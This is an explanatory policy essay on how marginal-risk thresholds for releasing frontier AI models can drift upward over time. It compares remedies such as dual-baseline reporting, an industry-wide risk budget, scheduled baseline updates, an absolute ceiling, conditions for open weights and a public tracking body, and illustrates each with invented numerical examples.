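A more fundamental objection to a threshold fixed in 2021 is that every useful model may eventually cross it. If a cheap model on a phone is rated High in 2030, the label no longer helps a regulator decide which models need the most attention. Small developers may have to pay for safeguards on products that add almost nothing to what attackers can already do. The pressure to change the threshold will also be greatest when many models are crossing it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness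 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, although the company described its new measures as part of an effort to tighten standards.

If every model crosses the threshold, though, that is important information about how far the danger has risen since 2021. Moving the baseline date forward would make the models look less dangerous without reducing the danger. A regulator that needs to distinguish between models can keep the old threshold and add higher ones. OpenAI already has a higher threshold, Critical, at which it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

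Crossing the threshold may also become cheaper. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse many existing ones. A small company might be able to buy a filter or run its product through a host that provides one.

This reply does not help developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For them, a threshold fixed in 2021 could amount to a permanent ban on releasing any model above it, even one much weaker than those already in circulation. The ban would disadvantage researchers and small businesses and might prevent very little harm. A regulator could reasonably make an exception, but under an anchored baseline it would have to admit that it was allowing a model above the original limit, whereas under a rolling baseline the model would pass without an exception.

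## Proposals to stop drift, and how each would work

Each fixed baseline now in force belongs to one company's policy or one law, and none limits the total risk that all developers add. Researchers have suggested ways to limit that total, or at least to make it visible. Two further ideas, a risk budget shared by all releases and a timetable for updating baselines, follow from the arithmetic of drift, but nobody seems to have worked them out as policy for catastrophic AI risk.

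The six releases in the earlier series add 0.15, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20 percentage points to the yearly risk. Under a rolling baseline with a 0.2-point margin, all six are allowed, and the yearly risk rises from 1.0% to 2.0%.

### Reporting risk against both baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers name the baseline they use. A developer could also report its results against both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. If the starting level of 1.0% includes no risk from AI, the developer of the sixth model would report that the model adds 0.20 points to the existing risk, and that AI as a whole has added 1.00 point.

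*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives some support for using both figures. It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but calls it "a slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with a developer's earlier ones.

Reporting alone does not limit anything, so all six models would still pass. Its effect depends on whether someone acts on the larger figure, as Alaga and Chen recognise when they urge developers to prepare to reduce aggregate risk. If the six releases happen in one year, the risk rises by about one percentage point over that year. A government that considers 1.8% unacceptable and needs six months to introduce better screening of DNA orders would then have to start when the risk is about 1.3%. It would not know when that was if it saw only increments of 0.20 points or less.

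### Estimating a pre-AI baseline without a trial

Researchers have trouble recreating a world without AI in trials. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, describes how to build the baseline from separate estimates instead. Analysts choose a scenario with a particular attacker, target and method. They estimate how many such attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. For the baseline, they assume attackers use little or no AI.

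Where historical records are lacking, experts follow a structured procedure to give and revise a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to estimate a range for the total harm.

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to ransomware attacks on small companies, among other scenarios. An invented case shows the calculation. Suppose 40 criminal groups each make two attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. The expected number of successful attacks is

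40 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year.

At $5 million each, the expected damage is $4 million a year. If existing AI models raise the three success rates to 60%, 40% and 20%, the damage rises to $19.2 million. A new model then raises the last rate to 25% and the damage to $24 million. The new model adds $4.8 million to the post-AI baseline, while AI as a whole adds $20 million to the pre-AI one.

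Few people are experts in both AI and a particular danger, so SaferAI also explored using language models as estimators, after comparing their estimates with human experts' estimates. Agreement between the two would not prove the figures right, because both may share the same mistake.

The method also lets analysts update the baseline for changes that have nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, they can raise their estimate of the number of capable attackers while still leaving AI models out of the baseline. Analysts can also test the method's predictions. If they predict that AI will multiply damage by ten and recorded damage does not rise, they have a reason to revise the risk model.

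The estimates are weakest for the rarest and worst attacks. Suppose no biological attack of a certain kind has happened in 30 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly chance could still be as high as about 9.5%. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a baseline of 1.0% from one of 2.0%, the whole rise in the six-release example. Most of the precision would have to come from expert judgement about the separate steps.

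### A budget that all releases use up

Under a shared budget, a regulator would set a starting level of risk, R0, and an amount, B, that all later releases together may add. The total permitted risk would be R0 + B, regardless of the number of developers. This is the anchored test with a larger margin that the whole industry shares.

With a budget of 0.5 points, the first three models in the example pass without extra safeguards and use 0.45. The fourth would add 0.20, but only 0.05 remains, so its developer must remove the other 0.15 with safeguards. The fifth and sixth are not allowed to add any risk, so the risk stays at 1.5%.

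Existing proposals contain parts of this idea. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a "risk budget" to limit the risk from the datasets, hardware and models within one AI system. Their method updates its estimate of each part's contribution as the system operates, and changes how the system uses any part that looks too risky. The same method could be applied to developers instead of parts, though Banerjee and Raju do not propose this. They also caution that parts may interact, so the share of risk assigned to each depends partly on how the shares are calculated. The same would be true of two developers whose models are more dangerous together.

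*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly industry-wide limit on the computing that companies use to run models for consumers. Its purpose is efficiency, but its account of pollution markets is still useful here. In a cap-and-trade programme, the government fixes total emissions and companies trade allowances. In a credit programme, each company must buy credits if its emissions exceed its baseline, but nothing caps total emissions, which can rise as the economy grows. A marginal risk criterion likewise sets no cap on total risk.

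United States air-quality law comes closer to a shared risk budget. In areas where the air is cleaner than the national standards, the Clean Air Act limits how far the concentration of certain pollutants may rise above a baseline. This limit is called an "increment". In most such areas, the increment for sulphur dioxide is 20 micrograms per cubic metre as a yearly average. Emissions from large plants count towards the increment if construction began after 6 January 1975, or after 20 October 2010 for fine particles, which the government began regulating later. Emissions from smaller sources count once the first large plant in the area has applied for a permit under these rules. Regulators have usually let applicants use the increment in the order they apply. The concentration must also stay below the national standard, even if some of the increment is left.

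Two features would be hard to copy. First, inspectors can measure sulphur dioxide directly, but nobody can measure the risk of a pandemic that way. Second, a plant that closes gives back its share of the increment. A developer that withdraws a closed model could do the same, provided no other model offers the same dangerous capability. An open-weight model would use its share permanently unless better defences restored it.

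### Updating the baseline on a schedule

A regulator could instead fix the baseline for a set period, then move it to the current level of risk and publish its reasons. In the example, suppose the margin is 0.2 percentage points per period and the regulator updates the baseline after the third release. The first three models could together raise the risk to at most 1.20%, and the next three to at most 1.40%.

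Each update permits another full margin, so after k updates the permitted total is

R0 + (k + 1)·d.

With a 0.2-point margin and yearly updates, the permitted risk would reach 3.0% after ten years. It would still drift upward, but with time rather than with the number of models developers release. A large margin would remove most of the benefit. If each period allowed an increase of 0.5 points, the six releases could raise the risk to 1.95%, almost as high as under a rolling baseline.

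The published reasons may matter more than the delay. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, compares the earlier and later wording of a threshold for AI research. The earlier version covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later one covers only a model that "has been used" that way, so a model with the ability no longer qualifies until someone uses it. Readers could easily miss the deletion of two words, but with a scheduled review they would know when to check for changes.

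A regulator could stop drift altogether by anchoring the baseline and correcting it only for causes other than AI. It could move the baseline for cheaper laboratory equipment or a new war, but never for an AI release, so the risk added by AI would still count against the original margin.

### A ceiling as well as a margin

With an absolute ceiling, a release could add no more risk than the margin, and the total risk afterwards could not exceed a fixed level. If the margin is 0.2 points and the ceiling is 1.6%, the first three models raise the risk to 1.45%, so the fourth can add only 0.15 points and the last two can add none.

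A ceiling works like a budget until something other than AI changes the risk. Suppose better DNA screening lowers the risk by 0.3 points after the third release, from 1.45% to 1.15%. A 1.6% ceiling would then leave room for another 0.45 points, while a 0.5-point budget would still have only 0.05 left unless its holder gave credit for the screening. The ceiling limits the total risk, whatever its cause, but it also lets AI developers use up safety gains that other people achieved.

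The main obstacle is that somebody must state the ceiling and measure the total. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. AI also lacks the long failure records that make aviation's limits workable.

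Because estimates of total risk are uncertain, a regulator must also choose which estimate to compare with the ceiling, and the ceiling's wording may not make that choice clear. If analysts' best estimate is 1.5%, with a plausible range from 0.5% to 4.5%, the best estimate is below a 1.6% ceiling but the top of the range is far above it. A regulator that used the 4.5% figure to be cautious would block every further increase, while one that used the best estimate would have to accept a substantial chance that the risk was already too high.

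*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings instead of a single number. These lines may be easier to agree on than a number, but they do not show how many small increases a regulator can allow before an unacceptable outcome becomes likely.

### Conditions for releasing weights

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate, not on the basis of "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure." Excluding precedent matters most for drift, because a developer that cites a rival's open model to justify a release is relying on precedent.

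The Centre for Future Generations, which published the proposal, wants government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and documented tests. It points to safety cases, which are structured arguments that support precise claims about a system with evidence. It would prefer formal international standards in the long run, but considers setting them too slow a process for AI, so it recommends interim steps.

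Suppose the developers of the second, fourth and sixth models in the example planned to release them openly but cannot meet the conditions. They instead offer the models as closed services, with safeguards that stop three quarters of the added risk. Each of these models then adds 0.05 percentage points, and the total after six releases is 1.55%. The rule targets open models, where the ratchet is strongest because developers cannot withdraw them as they can closed models. It does not limit the total risk from models that meet the conditions.

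Whether tiers prevent drift also depends on how they are defined. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It argues that evaluations of open models should begin at lower capability levels than those of closed models, because a closed service's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. But its tiers of scrutiny are set relative to the best closed models, so they can loosen as those models improve. Basing the tiers on a fixed level of danger would prevent this.

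### A public body that tracks the total

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors concentrated on individual banks and had few tools for dangers building up across many banks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sees the same gap in AI and proposes a public coordinator. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to the coordinator. It would pass each report to a group of specialists who have already prepared a response, and would combine measurements across companies.

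Mehta's main measure multiplies the computing used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach (how many systems and users it can affect). Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.4, would rate 2 × 10²⁵. If another company then released a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy score would fall to 0.25 and its rating would halve, although the model had not changed.

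Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate for monitoring a whole industry, and the computing figure does not shrink in the same way. But if every system became twice as autonomous at once, no rating would change. The proposal also tightens safeguards when the combined measure grows quickly and relaxes them in calmer periods, so a slow, steady rise might never trigger a response. The coordinator could correct for this by also recording the ratings in the units of a fixed year, much as economists measure growth in constant prices.

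The proposal would at first cover only systems that companies use internally, so it would not track the public releases that drive baseline drift. It suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI for the American role, but neither has the power to require such reports. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Williams and colleagues warned that gradual increases are more likely to go unnoticed without a body watching the total, but they left remedies to later briefs in their series.

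| Proposal | Status for catastrophic AI risk | Rule in the example | Risk after six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports against both baselines | Extends a published recommendation | Only the 0.2-point margin | 2.00% |
| Shared budget | Logical possibility | 0.5 points for all releases | 1.50% |
| Scheduled updates | Logical possibility | 0.2 points per period, one update | 1.40% |
| Ceiling and margin | Combines existing ideas | 0.2 points each, 1.6% in total | 1.60% |
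| Conditions for open weights | Published proposal | Three models stay closed | 1.55% |
| Public tracking | Published proposal, for internal systems | Only the 0.2-point margin | 2.00% |

The order of the totals depends on the invented limits. After six more releases of the same sizes, the budget and the ceiling would still hold the risk at 1.50% and 1.60%, respectively. Scheduled updates at the same interval would let it reach 1.80%, and the conditions for open weights, 2.10%.

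### Who would hold the budget

Someone has to decide how much of the budget each release uses. A company cannot do this for the industry, because it does not see its rivals' confidential tests and it benefits from a low figure for its own models. An industry body could see more of the tests, but its members would share an interest in a generous budget. A government agency would be more independent, but it would need legal power to obtain test results and refuse a release.

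Mehta wants the specialist groups to be independent of the companies whose reports they receive. Company staff could take turns serving on the groups but would be recused from cases where they have a conflict of interest. For international coverage, the proposal follows banking, where national supervisors apply standards agreed by an international committee. A risk budget would need closer coordination, with governments dividing a single budget between them, because an attacker in one country can use a model from another. If two governments each allowed 0.5 points, developers could add a full point to the risk that everyone faces.

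Reporting against two baselines is the easiest proposal to start with, because a developer can do it without waiting for any of this. One country could also introduce conditions for open weights on its own. A ceiling needs at least an agreed estimate of the total, and it raises the same question of who may use the room left under it.

### Latecomers

A budget rewards whoever releases first. In the example, the first three developers need no extra safeguards, while the fifth must remove all the risk its model would add, even if that model is safer than the second. If the early developers are large companies and the later ones are start-ups or public laboratories, the rule protects the companies that used most of the budget.

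The regulator could reserve a share for newcomers or sell allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would let companies save unused allowances or sell them, and risk allowances could work the same way. A developer with cheap safeguards would then use them and sell its allowance to one whose safeguards cost more. But trading works best when every unit does the same harm, and AI developers have no agreed unit for comparing help with a cyberattack to help with a pathogen.

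Later developers can also have an advantage. If the first model to reach a dangerous level uses 0.20 points, an equally capable second model may add almost no risk and use none of the budget. Developers would then have a reason to wait for someone else to go first. The regulator could assign part of the first developer's share to later developers, but it would then be counting risk against them that their own releases did not add.

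Scheduled baseline updates leave more room for developers who release later, because each period brings a new allowance for added risk, but those repeated allowances also let total risk keep rising. A ceiling on total risk, like a budget, leaves later developers little room once the risk is close to the limit.

### Developers outside the rules

Suppose a developer in a country without the budget publishes an open model that adds 0.30 points. If the regulator counts it, the developers who follow the rules have only 0.20 points left to share. If the regulator ignores it, the total can reach 1.8% even if everyone else stays within the budget. Counting it preserves the limit on the total but penalizes careful developers for a careless one's release. Counting it could also give a developer outside the budget a reason to release a dangerous model, because the release would restrict its competitors.

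A ceiling on total risk has to count the outside model. If that model alone takes the risk above the ceiling, forbidding further increases cannot bring the risk back down. The government would need better defences or an agreement with the other country.

*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of this with open weights. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 strict protections in 2025, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on combined capability tests. Özcan and colleagues accept that those tests did not measure the dangers that concerned Anthropic, so the example is better evidence that the companies' standards differed than that their models were equally dangerous. Shared tests could help establish how dangerous each model is, but they would not require anyone outside the scheme to keep a model closed.

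Z.ai helped write the open-weight framework, which suggests that developers outside the United States and Europe may accept some common rules. But the framework is voluntary, so other developers can ignore it. Public tracking and reports against both baselines work best for developers who haven't adopted the framework, because they can include a model without its developer's cooperation. Anyone can download and test an open model.

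### Safeguards that an open model has overtaken

A fixed risk budget does not have to require costly filters on a closed model after an equally capable open model has made them nearly useless. If removing the filters would add no risk, doing so uses none of the budget.

The regulator would have to test that claim against the conditions Williams and colleagues set out. In the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers, 60 could not use the open model, so removing the closed model's filters would still use part of the budget. That amount might fall as people learn to run the open model.

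The two baselines are useful for different decisions. Strict filters on the closed model may not be worth their drawbacks if it adds 0.01 points compared with public models. But if AI as a whole has added 1.00 point since the pre-AI baseline, the danger still needs attention, probably through measures that work whichever model an attacker uses.

In principle, a regulator could let a developer replace an ineffective safeguard with a contribution to defence. For example, a company might stop maintaining a filter that prevents 0.01 points of risk if it paid for DNA screening that prevented 0.05. The exchange would lower total risk by 0.04 points, but only if the screening would not have happened anyway. It could still be a bad trade if the filter also protected users from accidents.
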